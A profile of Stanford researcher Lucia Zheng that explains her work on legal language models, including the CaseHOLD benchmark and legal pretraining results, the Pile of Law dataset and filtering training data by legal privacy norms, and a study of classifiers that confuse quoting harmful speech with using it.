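# Lucia Zheng: research on legal language models at Stanford

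## Education, affiliations and present role

Lucia Zheng is studying for both a JD, the degree American lawyers take, and a PhD in computer science at Stanford University, where she works on language models and the law. She belongs to the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) and to the Stanford NLP Group, which works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Since 2021 she has co-written papers on a test built from court holdings (CaseHOLD), a large collection of legal text (Pile of Law), a set of legal training instructions (LawInstruct) and a benchmark for legal search.

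A language model is a program trained on text to predict missing or following words. People can then use it for other language tasks. Pretraining is the first, expensive stage of training. Engineers take a large body of unlabelled text, hide some of the words, and adjust the program's internal numbers so that it gives the hidden words a higher probability. The hidden words serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to annotate the text. After training on enough legal text, a model should give "dismiss" a much higher probability than "swim" as the next word in "the court granted the motion to".

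Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as contract clauses that lawyers have marked as fair or unfair. It needs much less data than pretraining. To test whether pretraining and fine-tuning helped, researchers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Legal benchmarks are hard to build because each question needs one right answer, and lawyers disagree about many of the most important questions.

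### Training and present post

Zheng received a B.S. and an M.S. in computer science from Stanford in 2022, according to her undated profile on RegLab's site. The CaseHOLD paper, with Zheng as first author, came out in 2021, so she began working on legal models before she finished either degree.

Zheng's doctoral advisers are Daniel E. Ho, Christopher Manning and Peter Henderson, according to *About Me*, an undated page on her personal site. Her funding comes from the Stanford Interdisciplinary Graduate Fellowship, a three-year award for current doctoral students doing interdisciplinary research. She appears under computer science in *All 2024 Fellows*, the award list of Stanford's office for graduate education (VPGE). Three years from 2024 would take the fellowship into 2027.

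Her site also lists affiliations with Princeton University's Polaris Lab, which is Henderson's research group, and its Center for Information Technology Policy. On the site's *Connect* page, she wrote that she was spending a research quarter at Princeton until January 2026, so the text dates from that month or earlier. There is no announcement of a change of post since then on her site or in RegLab's *News*, which runs to November 2026.

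Zheng is a Graduate Student Fellow at the RegLab. Her profile there lists her as a PhD student and doesn't mention the law degree, so it may be older than her own page. At the law school, she leads the Stanford Animal Protection Pro Bono Project, is president of the Stanford Law and Technology Association, and holds offices in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence and Law Society and the American Constitution Society. She is also a member editor of the *Stanford Law Review* and appears on its July 2025 masthead for volume 78 (Stanford Law Review, *Editorial Board*, 2025).

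### The RegLab

At the RegLab, engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers work with government agencies, from federal departments to cities. According to its *About* page, the lab aims to build "the evidence base and technology for effective government". Philanthropic donations fund the lab, and its projects cover compliance, adjudication, policy and research methods.

According to her profile, Zheng works on natural language processing (NLP) for mass adjudication, in which agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as claims for disability or veterans' benefits. RegLab says these decisions affect thousands of immigrants, veterans and disabled people each day. The material is nearly all text, including applications, medical records, hearing transcripts and written decisions. Supervisors can read only a small fraction of it, so software could help by finding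 relevant passages in a file or detecting when two offices treat similar cases differently. But a fault in the software would be repeated across thousands of claims.

RegLab reported in September 2023 that its researchers' findings of racial disparities had led the Internal Revenue Service to overhaul how it selects tax returns for audit. That December, it reported that a study of veterans' benefits had prompted an inquiry by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and then a congressional hearing.

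Much of the lab's recent work is about AI. In January 2024 it reported that three general-purpose language models often hallucinated when asked about law, meaning they produced false statements or citations that looked genuine. A second study that May found the same problem in two popular AI tools made for legal work. In 2025 the lab introduced STARA, a tool that searches entire bodies of statutes, and worked with the San Francisco City Attorney to find outdated sections of the city's code. In autumn 2026 it took on the independent evaluation of AskCA, California's AI assistant for state and local services, and began work with Colorado and Maryland on a tool to simplify enrollment for unemployment insurance. In November 2026 it announced research that used documented cases of AI hallucination to calibrate detectors and track the spread of generative AI in the courts of four states. The lab's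 announcements do not credit Zheng with a part in any of these projects.

### Advisers and collaborators

Ho directs the RegLab and is the William Benjamin Scott and Luna M. Scott Professor of Law at Stanford. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho* also lists a chair in political science and a courtesy appointment in computer science. His field is administrative law, which governs how agencies act and decide. According to his Stanford biography, he has also served in government, on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and as Senior Advisor on Responsible AI at the US Department of Labor.

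Manning founded the Stanford NLP Group and is the Thomas M. Siebel Professor in Machine Learning, with appointments in linguistics and computer science, according to the Stanford NLP Group's page *Christopher Manning*, which he last changed in June 2026. From 2010 onward he worked on neural methods for language, including word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) and pretraining models on raw text. He co-wrote standard textbooks on statistical NLP and on information retrieval. He is also a member of the RegLab.

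Henderson finished a JD and a PhD, the same combination Zheng is now pursuing, at Stanford in 2023. He is now an assistant professor at Princeton, with appointments in computer science, the School of Public and International Affairs and the Center for Information Technology Policy, according to Princeton University's *Peter Henderson*. He remains a faculty affiliate of the Stanford lab, according to RegLab's *Peter Henderson*.

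Neel Guha, a frequent co-author of Zheng's but not her adviser, also trained in both law and computer science. His curriculum vitae lists a Stanford JD in 2026, a computer science PhD expected the same year, and a post as associate professor at Columbia Law School from 2026. He led the many lawyers and computer scientists who built LegalBench (2023), a benchmark of legal reasoning that Zheng and her co-authors later used to test LawInstruct.

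These people work closely together. The computer science bibliography dblp lists six published papers by Zheng on its page *Lucia Zheng*, last updated in June 2025. Henderson is an author of five, and Ho, Manning and Guha are authors of four each. Zheng is first author of two, CaseHOLD and the retrieval benchmark. In his own list of publications, Guha marks both her name and his with an asterisk on those two papers, which usually means equal contribution. He also lists a best-paper award from the 2021 conference where CaseHOLD appeared.

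So a small group of researchers built the datasets, trained models on them and wrote several of the tests then used to evaluate those models. This is common in a young specialty, and it has kept the questions consistent from paper to paper. But agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement from a separate group would be.

The paper furthest from both this circle and law is *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), in which Gligoric, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues studied whether language models can distinguish a person who makes a harmful claim from one who quotes it to rebut it.

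### Two large reports

Zheng is also a coauthor of two very large collaborative reports from Stanford, and it is unclear how much of either to credit to her. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", first released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, was designed to test many language models under common conditions. It has fifty authors. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and Tony Lee are listed first, and Guha's curriculum vitae marks those three with asterisks. From the eleventh name onward, the order is alphabetical by first name. Zheng is twenty-ninth, between Laurel Orr and Mert Yüksekgönül, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed.

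"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) is even longer, and more than a hundred people wrote it. It surveys foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and it popularized the term. The dblp list of Zheng's papers omits this report. Guha claims credit as a contributing author of its sections on legal applications and on legality. Zheng might have worked on those sections too, but his credit is not evidence that she did. Neither report is a good guide to her individual views.

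### Applied work

Besides her papers, Zheng describes building computational tools with the US Department of Labor, the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender and the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, for administrative adjudication, legal and policy analysis, and regulatory enforcement. She doesn't give dates, name the tools, or say which partner wanted what or whether any of them put the software into daily use. The tools may have had little in common beyond the technique, since a public defender represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, while the Department of Labor enforces rules and decides claims.

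She describes two law school projects in more detail. For the Leadership Counsel for Justice and Accountability, an advocacy group in California, she researched air monitoring and compliance with air permits in the San Joaquin Valley, which produced a legal brief, a technical plan and an interactive map. For Animal Partisan, an animal advocacy group, she studied how language models could identify fact patterns in environmental litigation. A fact pattern is the set of circumstances that makes one case legally similar to another, and finding one by keyword is hard because two courts may describe the same circumstances in different words. The 2025 retrieval benchmark addresses a closely related problem.

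Before graduate school she worked as an engineer on LinkedIn's newsfeed, Khan Academy's servers, Meta's content integrity tools and the polling methods of a startup called Change Research.

### Stated interests and public views

Zheng describes her earlier research as using law to find weak points in language models, including reasoning by analogy, ambiguity of interpretation and "epistemic calibration". A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it rates as 80 percent likely to be right should be right. A lawyer can work with a model that often has low confidence in its answers, as long as it indicates which ones.

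More recently she has turned to information-seeking by language model agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over several steps, such as running a search, opening a document and then deciding what to search for next. Most benchmarks include every fact the model needs. A lawyer with a new client, however, has an incomplete story and has to work out which missing fact would change the advice and whether it is worth finding out. To do this well, an agent needs to represent what it currently takes to be true and revise that when new evidence comes in. Zheng says she is thinking about both problems and draws on philosophy and cognitive science for them. So far, information-seeking by agents is a stated research direction and not the main subject of any of the six papers on the dblp list.

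She names two concerns about governance, traceability and how to measure what "platform and provider-side design choices" contribute to later effects. Traceability generally means being able to follow an outcome back to the system, data or decision that produced it. Suppose that one company trains a model, a second company puts it into a chat product with its own settings, and a user of the product comes to harm. The model, the settings and the user's own conduct may all have contributed. To assign responsibility, a court or regulator would have to estimate the causal effect of each one as well as apply the law.

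In *Connect* she also invites collaborators on "legal frameworks and evidentiary standards for AI claims". This could mean the proof a company should have to offer when it claims that its system is safe or accurate, or the weight a court should give to a statement that an AI system produced. Zheng does not say which she means, but her interest in the traceability of AI systems fits the first reading somewhat better.

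The public record of her positions on AI governance and safety consists almost entirely of these short statements and her joint papers. Her closest colleagues have said much more. Guha and Ho helped write "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem", a 2024 law review article on whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI are feasible, and Ho contributed to the June 2025 report of California's working group on frontier models. Zheng did not co-write the article, and working in the same lab as Guha and Ho does not mean she agrees with its conclusions.

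## 2021: CaseHOLD and when legal pretraining helps

Lawyers widely believe that legal language is distinct in its vocabulary, meanings and style of reasoning. If they are right, a language model trained on a lot of legal text should outperform one trained only on general text. Yet by 2021 several research teams had tried this and gained little. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), Zheng, Guha, Brandon Anderson, Henderson and Ho asked whether the idea or the tests were at fault.

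Domain pretraining means pretraining a model on text from one field, here law, instead of or in addition to general text. Most teams started from BERT, a Google model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. BERT converts a passage into numbers rather than writing text, and a small extra layer, fine-tuned for the task, converts those numbers into an answer.

Zheng and colleagues list earlier attempts at legal pretraining that brought small gains or none. One team pretrained BERT on a private collection of contracts and gained 0.4 to 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. Another used Chinese legal documents and did no better than older networks without pretraining. In 2020 Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues released LEGAL-BERT, which gained between 0.8 and 2.5 points on human rights cases and contracts. (It is a different model from the Legal-BERT that Zheng and her co-authors trained.) A fourth team pretrained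 a BERT variant on 1.6 million court cases, and its accuracy on bar exam questions rose only from 32.8 to 36.1 percent. In biomedicine, by contrast, the same method had brought gains of 6 to 9 points on question answering.

Zheng and her co-authors suspected that the available tests were poorly suited to showing whether legal pretraining helps. Legal pretraining has little room to improve results on a task so easy that ordinary BERT already scores nearly perfectly. It is also of little use if the task's text looks nothing like the pretraining text. They thought the available tests would tend to be easy because labelling legal text takes lawyers' time, and a company is unlikely to pay for it unless it expects the software to work.

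### Building the questions

The new test uses holdings, the legal rules that courts apply to the facts of a case and that later courts can rely on. First-year law students practise finding and restating holdings, so the task is a basic one for lawyers.

When an American judge cites a case, the citation often ends with a parenthesis that begins "holding that" and sums up the cited case's rule. The researchers searched Harvard's corpus of US court decisions for these parentheses and replaced each one with a blank. The text before the blank became the question, and the missing parenthesis became the right answer. This gave them 53,137 questions without paying a lawyer to label them, because judges had already written the answers.

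Each question also has four wrong answers, which are real holdings from other citations. The researchers chose them using TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight than common ones. They took the holdings most similar to the right answer, up to a similarity of 0.75, because a holding above that cap might mean practically the same thing as the right answer.

In the paper's example, a court considering a dispute over the restaurant name Del Monico's finds that the plaintiffs adequately alleged harm to the public, because customers were likely to confuse the defendants' restaurants with theirs. The court then cites a 2011 case, *CommScope*, with the holding left blank. The right answer is that a plaintiff stated a valid claim by alleging that the defendant deliberately registered a corporate name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's trademark. The wrong answers concern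 a broken promise to buy insurance, interference with business, inducement to breach a contract, and a claim brought in an individual capacity. All five concern whether a plaintiff "stated a claim", so that phrase doesn't distinguish them, but only the right answer involves confusingly similar names.

A reader who knew no law could also solve the example by matching names, because the right answer contains "CommScope", the name of the case in the citation. The model is never given the cited opinion, so the task differs somewhat from the law student's exercise of reading a case and working out its holding.

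### Five models and a control

The Harvard corpus held 3,446,187 decisions from federal and state courts since 1965, or 37 gigabytes of text against 15 for BERT's original books and Wikipedia. The researchers set aside a random tenth of the decisions to make CaseHOLD and pretrained on the rest, so no question came from a decision that the legal models had read. They compared five models:

- a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, as a simple baseline
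- BERT, pretrained for one million steps
- BERT (double), the same model after another million steps on English Wikipedia
- Legal-BERT, which is BERT after another million steps on court decisions
- Custom Legal-BERT, trained from scratch on court decisions for two million steps, with a legal vocabulary.

The vocabulary matters because BERT splits text into words and word fragments from a fixed list of about 30,500. If a legal term isn't on the list, BERT breaks it into several fragments. For the custom model, the researchers built a new list of 32,000 words and fragments from about 13 million sentences in court decisions.

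BERT (double) is the control for training length. Some earlier studies had compared ordinary BERT with a specialist model that had trained for longer, so any gain might have come from the extra training. Here, BERT (double) and both legal models trained for two million steps. The control is still imperfect, because Legal-BERT trained on new text in its second million steps, while BERT (double) trained on Wikipedia again.

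A model answers a CaseHOLD question by pairing the passage with each of the five candidate holdings, scoring each pair, and choosing the holding with the highest score.

### The scores

The researchers fine-tuned every model on CaseHOLD and on two older tasks. Overruling has 2,400 sentences from court decisions, and the model must classify whether each one overrules an earlier case. Terms of Service has 9,414 clauses from online consumer contracts, and the model must identify those that are potentially unfair under EU law.

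The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). CaseHOLD has no positive class, so they calculated F1 for each of the five answer positions and averaged the results (macro F1). In practice this is almost the same as the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score about 0.2.

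| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | BERT (double) | Legal-BERT | Custom Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | 0.910 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Terms of Service | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.399 | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.695 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.2 points on CaseHOLD is Custom Legal-BERT's lead over BERT (double). Its lead over ordinary BERT is 8.2 points. Legal-BERT, which uses BERT's own vocabulary, beats BERT (double) by 5.7 points. Custom Legal-BERT's further 1.5 points could come from its legal vocabulary, but it was also trained from scratch and spent twice as many steps on court decisions as Legal-BERT, so the vocabulary's share is unclear.

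The Terms of Service results show why the control, BERT (double), was worth including. Custom Legal-BERT beat ordinary BERT by 6.5 points, but another million steps of pretraining on Wikipedia accounted for 5.1 of those points, and Legal-BERT did worse than BERT (double). Overruling left little room for improvement because judges who overrule a case tend to use words like "overrule" and "disapprove". Even the BiLSTM scored 0.910 on that task.

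### Predicting the gain

Fully pretraining BERT can cost more than $1 million, according to one estimate the paper cites, so it would be useful to know in advance whether pretraining on legal text will help with a task. The researchers proposed a domain specificity score based on a model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. For each example in a task, they subtracted Legal-BERT's loss from BERT's, after pretraining but before any fine-tuning. They then averaged the differences, so a positive score means that Legal-BERT had the lower average loss.

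CaseHOLD scored 0.084, Overruling −0.028 and Terms of Service −0.085. The gains from legal pretraining fall in the same order, but with only three tasks, this would happen by chance one time in six. The tasks also differ in difficulty, length and number of examples. When the researchers gave more weight to higher-scoring questions within CaseHOLD, Legal-BERT's lead rose only from 5.9 to 6.7 points. They attribute this to the narrow range of scores within one task, which is plausible, but the evidence linking the score to the gains remains thin. The score is also hard to use in practice because calculating it requires a legal model that has already been pretrained.

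The results varied more clearly with the amount of labelled data. With a single training example, Legal-BERT led BERT (double) by 17.6 points, the largest gap at any size. The lead shrank as examples were added. Zheng and co-authors write that it washes out with plenty of data, but that is too strong, since a 5.9-point lead remained with the full training set of about 42,500 questions. Few legal projects have anything like that many labelled examples, so the small-data result is probably more useful in practice.

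### How far to trust the result

Zheng and coauthors warn that Legal-BERT may have learned to connect case names or other keywords with typical holdings. None of the test decisions was in its pretraining text, but many decisions can cite the same well-known case for the same rule. This would make the gain weaker evidence that the model had picked up legal reasoning, though the gain would still have some value because they regard knowing important cases as part of the task.

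In one experiment, Zheng and coauthors cut the passages, which average 136 words, to their first 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 words. Legal-BERT's lead averaged 6.2 points with more than 20 words and fell to 3.9 with five. The citation with the missing holding comes at the end of the passage, so most of these cuts would normally remove it. The name of the cited case therefore can't explain the whole lead, although other keywords might.

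Zheng and her coauthors also read questions on which the two models disagreed. In some, Legal-BERT seemed to respond to the difference between "may" and "must", or to the phrase "but see", which introduces a source that supports the opposite conclusion. But statistically, such phrases didn't predict where Legal-BERT did better. On a quarter of the test questions, both models were wrong.

The paper states that law students and lawyers solve the task with high accuracy, but its evidence is one law student's score of 0.94 on a pilot version. The pilot may have used a different similarity cap, and a lower cap would make the wrong answers easier to reject. So 0.94 is at best a rough indication of human performance.

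### Later tests of legal pretraining

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), which shares no authors with the CaseHOLD paper, soon provided a better check. It combines seven English-language legal datasets, including CaseHOLD, into one benchmark. It also tests Custom Legal-BERT, which it calls CaseLaw-BERT to distinguish it from Chalkidis's 2020 LEGAL-BERT.

On CaseHOLD, BERT scored 70.8 out of 100, LEGAL-BERT 75.3 and CaseLaw-BERT 75.4. LEGAL-BERT was one of the models whose small gains had created the puzzle, but here it beat BERT by 4.5 points. On LexGLUE's tests of contract clauses and EU legislation, it led by less than one point. This difference between tests for the same model is good evidence for the 2021 explanation.

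CaseLaw-BERT was pretrained only on US court decisions, with three times as much text as LEGAL-BERT's mixture of legislation, contracts and cases. Yet in LexGLUE it did no better than LEGAL-BERT on CaseHOLD, which is made from US court decisions. Its lead over BERT was 4.6 points, down from 8.2 in the original paper. The two teams split the questions differently and ran their own fine-tuning, so the absolute scores aren't comparable, but the smaller gap suggests that part of the original gain depended on how the experiment was set up.

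LexGLUE also helps fill the gap in the original control. RoBERTa, a general model of about BERT's size, was trained on ten times as much general text but scored only 71.4, so simply training on more text doesn't explain the legal models' lead. A larger RoBERTa, with about three times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 74.4 without special legal training. Chalkidis and colleagues called for bigger legal models and a much larger, more varied legal corpus, which Pile of Law partly provided in 2022.

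Legal pretraining still helps small models in 2026, though by less than it did in 2021. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026), Stammbach and Henderson continued pretraining ModernBERT, which had been trained on roughly 500 times as much text as BERT, on 8.3 million US court opinions. Its CaseHOLD score rose from 74.8 to 76.1, and a larger version's rose from 76.9 to 78.6. Training from scratch with the 2021 legal vocabulary, the best method in the original paper, now did worse than continued pretraining, at 74.9 and 75.0. One likely reason is that ModernBERT's general vocabulary already handles legal terms well. It splits Supreme Court opinions into only 1.9 percent more pieces than the legal vocabulary does.

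### Scores of general models

Large general models took a few years to catch up. Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, gave 1,000 CaseHOLD questions to the first ChatGPT model available to developers. It scored 59.3 without fine-tuning, far below the small legal models. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, got 74.4 from GPT-4o, also without fine-tuning, and found that larger models in each family did better.

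In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models available in October 2026 on all 5,314 questions in the test set. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 88.2 percent correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 77.6 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 75.2. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these scores are not the limit of what current AI can do. Demir also took the legal BERT released with CaseHOLD, a five-year-old model with 110 million parameters, and fine-tuned it again. It reached 75.7 percent, level with Haiku on this one narrow task.

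The newer models may have been trained on the court decisions behind the questions. To test for memorization, Arvin had a language model replace the case names and citations in each passage with invented ones. GPT-4o's score fell only from 74.4 to 72.8. Demir repeated the experiment on 406 questions, and ten models lost between 0.5 and 5.7 points. These small drops also resolve much of the 2021 worry about case names, at least for these models, because the rewriting would remove a giveaway like "CommScope" from the passage. But the models have learned a lot of case law. Gemini chose the right holding 74.4 percent of the time when given only the citation.

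CaseHOLD is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, includes 1,000 CaseHOLD questions in its tests. The reason it gives is that the wrong answers are real holdings, so a model can't find the right one by surface pattern matching, but the *CommScope* question shows that sometimes it can. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classes CaseHOLD as a "traditional" dataset, meaning one not designed for large language models.

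CaseHOLD's biggest drawback for testing today's legal software may be that the right answer is always among the options, which a lawyer checking a citation can't count on. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Gemini picked a holding in 37.8 percent of those questions, and Haiku did so in 81.1 percent. The most cautious system in the study was Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It wrongly picked a holding in 30.1 percent, but it also chose "none of these" in about a quarter of the questions that included the right answer.

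## 2022 to 2024: Pile of Law and filtering training data by legal norms

The legal models tested on CaseHOLD learned from one kind of legal text, US court decisions. In July 2022, Stanford researchers released a much broader collection and used it to study what to remove from a model's training data. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass et al., 2022) proposed that developers follow the practice of courts and government agencies, which have long had to decide what they can publish about people.

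A model can memorize parts of its training text and repeat them. Text from the open web contains Social Security numbers, credit card details and criminal records, as well as hateful claims about religious and ethnic groups. Many developers filter their data by removing or masking private, offensive or poor-quality text before training. But whether a phrase is offensive can depend on who is speaking and why, and expectations of privacy differ between cultures, so different teams applied different standards. According to Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and Mark Krass looked at the datasets then in use and found none that developers had explicitly filtered for sensitive personal information.

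Krass, like Henderson, was a joint law and doctoral student. RegLab's page for the dataset and Guha's curriculum vitae both mark the two as joint first authors. The other authors, in order, are Zheng, Guha, Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Ho. They presented the work as a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. There is little public record of who did what, but the change history in Hugging Face's *pile-of-law* (2022) shows that a user called "zlucia", probably Zheng, edited the data-loading program in May 2022. Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets.

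### The collection and the argument

Pile of Law holds about 256 gigabytes of English text from 35 sources, nearly seven times as much as the court decisions collected for CaseHOLD. It includes court opinions, contracts, administrative rules, legislative records, legal codes and casebooks. One purpose was to train better legal models. Henderson hoped these models would eventually check lawyers' citations, find missing arguments and make legal help cheaper for people who can't afford a lawyer.

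The other purpose was to learn how governments protect privacy. When a court replaces an asylum seeker's name with initials, it has judged that the name should stay private. Other decisions contain full names because the court saw no reason to hide them. A model trained on thousands of both kinds of decision might learn when courts hide names, even if nobody has written the rule in a form that software can apply.

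A court that publishes its records has to weigh openness against harm to the people in them, and a developer choosing training data faces much the same choice. Courts and legislatures have worked on this problem for far longer, and they make their rules through public procedures, which gives those rules a legitimacy that an engineer's private choice lacks. Henderson and colleagues therefore suggest treating legal rules as a minimum standard for filtering.

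The similarity between courts and developers is limited, because courts publish decisions partly so that the public can check what judges do, and a company training a chatbot has no such duty. A court may have a good reason to print a litigant's name when the company doesn't. So the argument supports removing what courts withhold more strongly than it supports keeping what they publish.

### Rules on names and numbers

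According to the researchers' survey, no US jurisdiction reveals minors' names, Social Security numbers, financial account numbers or dates of birth. In federal civil cases, for example, court filings can normally give only a minor's initials, the year of a person's birth and the last four digits of an account number. A developer could write a filter for the numbers fairly easily, since software can search for patterns of digits. Filtering minors' names is harder because the software has to work out a person's age.

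Whether adults' names are disclosed depends on context. US courts usually name the parties to a civil case and disclose criminal records, but they often use pseudonyms for victims of sexual assault. Administrative judges, who decide cases inside government agencies, can choose to protect the names of people seeking disability benefits or asylum.

Other countries balance privacy and public access to court decisions differently. German courts normally remove the parties' names before publishing a decision, even when the parties are adults in an ordinary dispute. Canadian courts usually name the parties, but statutes and court orders ban publication of some names, including those of young offenders. CanLII, the main free database of Canadian decisions, has blocked search engines from indexing its cases, so it is harder to find someone's divorce by searching for their name. In China, rules the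 Supreme People's Court issued in 2016 require courts to mask names in family and inheritance disputes, and the names of victims and witnesses in criminal cases, when they put judgments online.

A filter based on German practice would therefore mask most litigants' names, while one based on American practice would keep most of them. Agencies within one country can differ just as sharply. Henderson and colleagues found physicians' names in about 26 percent of decisions from the US Department of Labor but in only 0.36 percent of decisions on veterans' claims. Both agencies handle claims that depend on medical evidence, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the roughly 70-to-1 gap. A model trained on both sets of decisions would get conflicting evidence about whether to name a doctor, so someone would still have to choose which agency's practice the filter should follow.

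### Can a model learn the privacy rules?

The researchers tested whether a model could pick up the contextual rules from examples. They used immigration appeals, in which some published decisions identify the person by initials. A federal regulation restricts disclosure of information from asylum applications, so there is a legal reason for the difference. They trained a classifier to read a paragraph and predict whether it should use a pseudonym, and it reached an F1 of about 80 percent. (Stanford HAI reported this as 80 percent accuracy, which is a different measure.)

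How impressive that is depends on how common initials were in the test. A program that always predicted initials would have an F1 of 67 percent if half the paragraphs called for them, and 80 percent if two-thirds did.

The researchers also checked what influenced the classifier. Mentions of asylum or torture made it more likely to predict that a paragraph should use initials, and had a larger effect than mentions of criminal offenses. This matches the law, which gives asylum seekers more protection than people with criminal records.

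Another experiment covered civil cases, where US courts sometimes let people sue under a name such as "Jane Doe" if the matter is sensitive and highly personal. As expected, a model trained on Pile of Law preferred "Jane Doe" in appropriate cases more strongly than a standard language model did, by about 3 points. The difference was small, and a developer would need a much more reliable model before using it to decide whose name to hide.

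Neither experiment settles whether the models learned a privacy norm or the style of certain legal documents. Asylum decisions share stock phrases and cite the same statutes, which a classifier could use to recognize the type of case. The researchers' evidence about asylum and torture shows that relevant subject matter affects the prediction, which suggests that the classifier doesn't respond only to formatting. But a classifier that had only learned to associate the word "torture" with initials would produce the same result.

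Testing the classifier on text that doesn't look legal would be a good way to separate the two explanations. A news story or forum post about someone fleeing torture can put that person in the same danger as a court decision, but without the legal phrasing. In 2022 the team said it wanted to extend the work in this direction, and asked whether a model could learn to hide asylum seekers' names in a dataset covering the whole internet. Testing on non-legal text also matters most in practice, because courts have already removed many sensitive names from their own decisions.

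### Toxicity filters and civil rights rulings

For offensive language, the researchers found nearly the opposite situation. Developers already had filters, and these removed far more than court standards would suggest.

A toxicity filter is usually a classifier that scores how offensive a piece of text is likely to be. The developer deletes everything that scores above a chosen cutoff. When the researchers applied existing filters to Pile of Law, they found that the filters could remove important parts of major civil rights rulings, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that led to the desegregation of American schools.

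A judge who strikes down a racist law usually has to describe it, and often quotes the people who defended it. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court ended state bans on interracial marriage in an opinion that quotes the trial judge's claim that God placed the races on separate continents and did not intend them to mix. A filter that reacts only to the quoted words cannot detect that the Court rejects the claim.

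Yet a filter that scores whole documents could keep *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision in which the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Length is probably part of the reason. *Dred Scott* and its separate opinions fill about 240 pages of the official reports, much of them formal argument about jurisdiction and citizenship, while *Loving* fills about a dozen. Offensive sentences make up a smaller share of a long document, so they affect its score less. A developer who deleted high-scoring documents could end up training a model on the defense of racial hierarchy without the rulings that rejected it.

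The researchers also found that adding the surrounding sentences to a passage lowered its toxicity score by 55 to 57 points. Some drop would make sense, because the surrounding text may show that the author is quoting a view to condemn it. But the filters also tended to remove toxic content from short texts and leave it in long ones, which suggests that scores also fall because longer text dilutes the toxic content. If so, whether a filter keeps a sentence depends heavily on whether the developer splits the text into sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, a choice that engineers often make for purely technical reasons.

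Henderson's advice was "to think more carefully before you take a filter off the shelf". For offensive language, the legal survey gave him less to offer as a replacement than it did for privacy. Courts publish offensive language when a case requires it, but their reasons for quoting a slur are little help in deciding how many slurs from internet forums belong in a training set.

### Objections to using the law

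The collection's most obvious limit is that it is mostly American. Its classifiers learned from US immigration appeals and US civil cases, so a developer in Germany would have good reason to reject the results. The researchers' own comparison of four countries supports this objection. They suggest that others could apply their method of learning from courts' past choices to different legal systems, but this would work only where courts publish enough decisions.

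A deeper objection is that legal norms can be unjust, as *Dred Scott* was when it was law. Henderson and colleagues write that they "do not take the position that legal rules are optimal nor monolithic", and they defend the rules mainly by pointing to the public procedures that produced them. This defense is reasonable for a minimum standard but weaker for a model that learns from what courts have done. In US civil cases, for instance, a person who wants a pseudonym usually has to ask for one. People without lawyers are probably less likely to know this, so a model trained on the outcomes could learn to protect some people less than others in the same position.

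Public records also contain sensitive material that should not be there. The researchers respond that courts and agencies have already filtered these records under rules meant to balance privacy and openness. This filtering lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The federal rule on redacting birth dates and account numbers in court filings took effect only in 2007, and it leaves the redacting to the parties and their lawyers, who make mistakes. Gathering records together, as a large training set does, can also do harm that the separate records don't. The US Supreme Court recognized this kind of harm in 1989, when it held that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal history even though the individual entries were public somewhere.

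### Quoting harmful words and using them

Two years later, Zheng and Jurafsky worked with three other Stanford researchers on why classifiers mistake a quotation for an endorsement. Their paper, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), studies counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hate speech or misinformation. It cites Pile of Law to show that people in legal settings also need to quote harmful statements.

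Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who writes that vaccines are dangerous uses the claim, while someone who writes "the claim that vaccines are dangerous is wrong" mentions it to reject it. The two sentences share most of their important words, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary will tend to treat them alike.

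The researchers used 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply to it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation.

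They then had the models detect hate speech or misinformation, as a platform would want. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the replies as hate speech and 10.2 percent as misinformation. Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring online comments, wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies to hate speech when set to detect toxicity. One older fake-news detector flagged 98 percent of the replies to misinformation, so it hardly distinguished them from the false claims.

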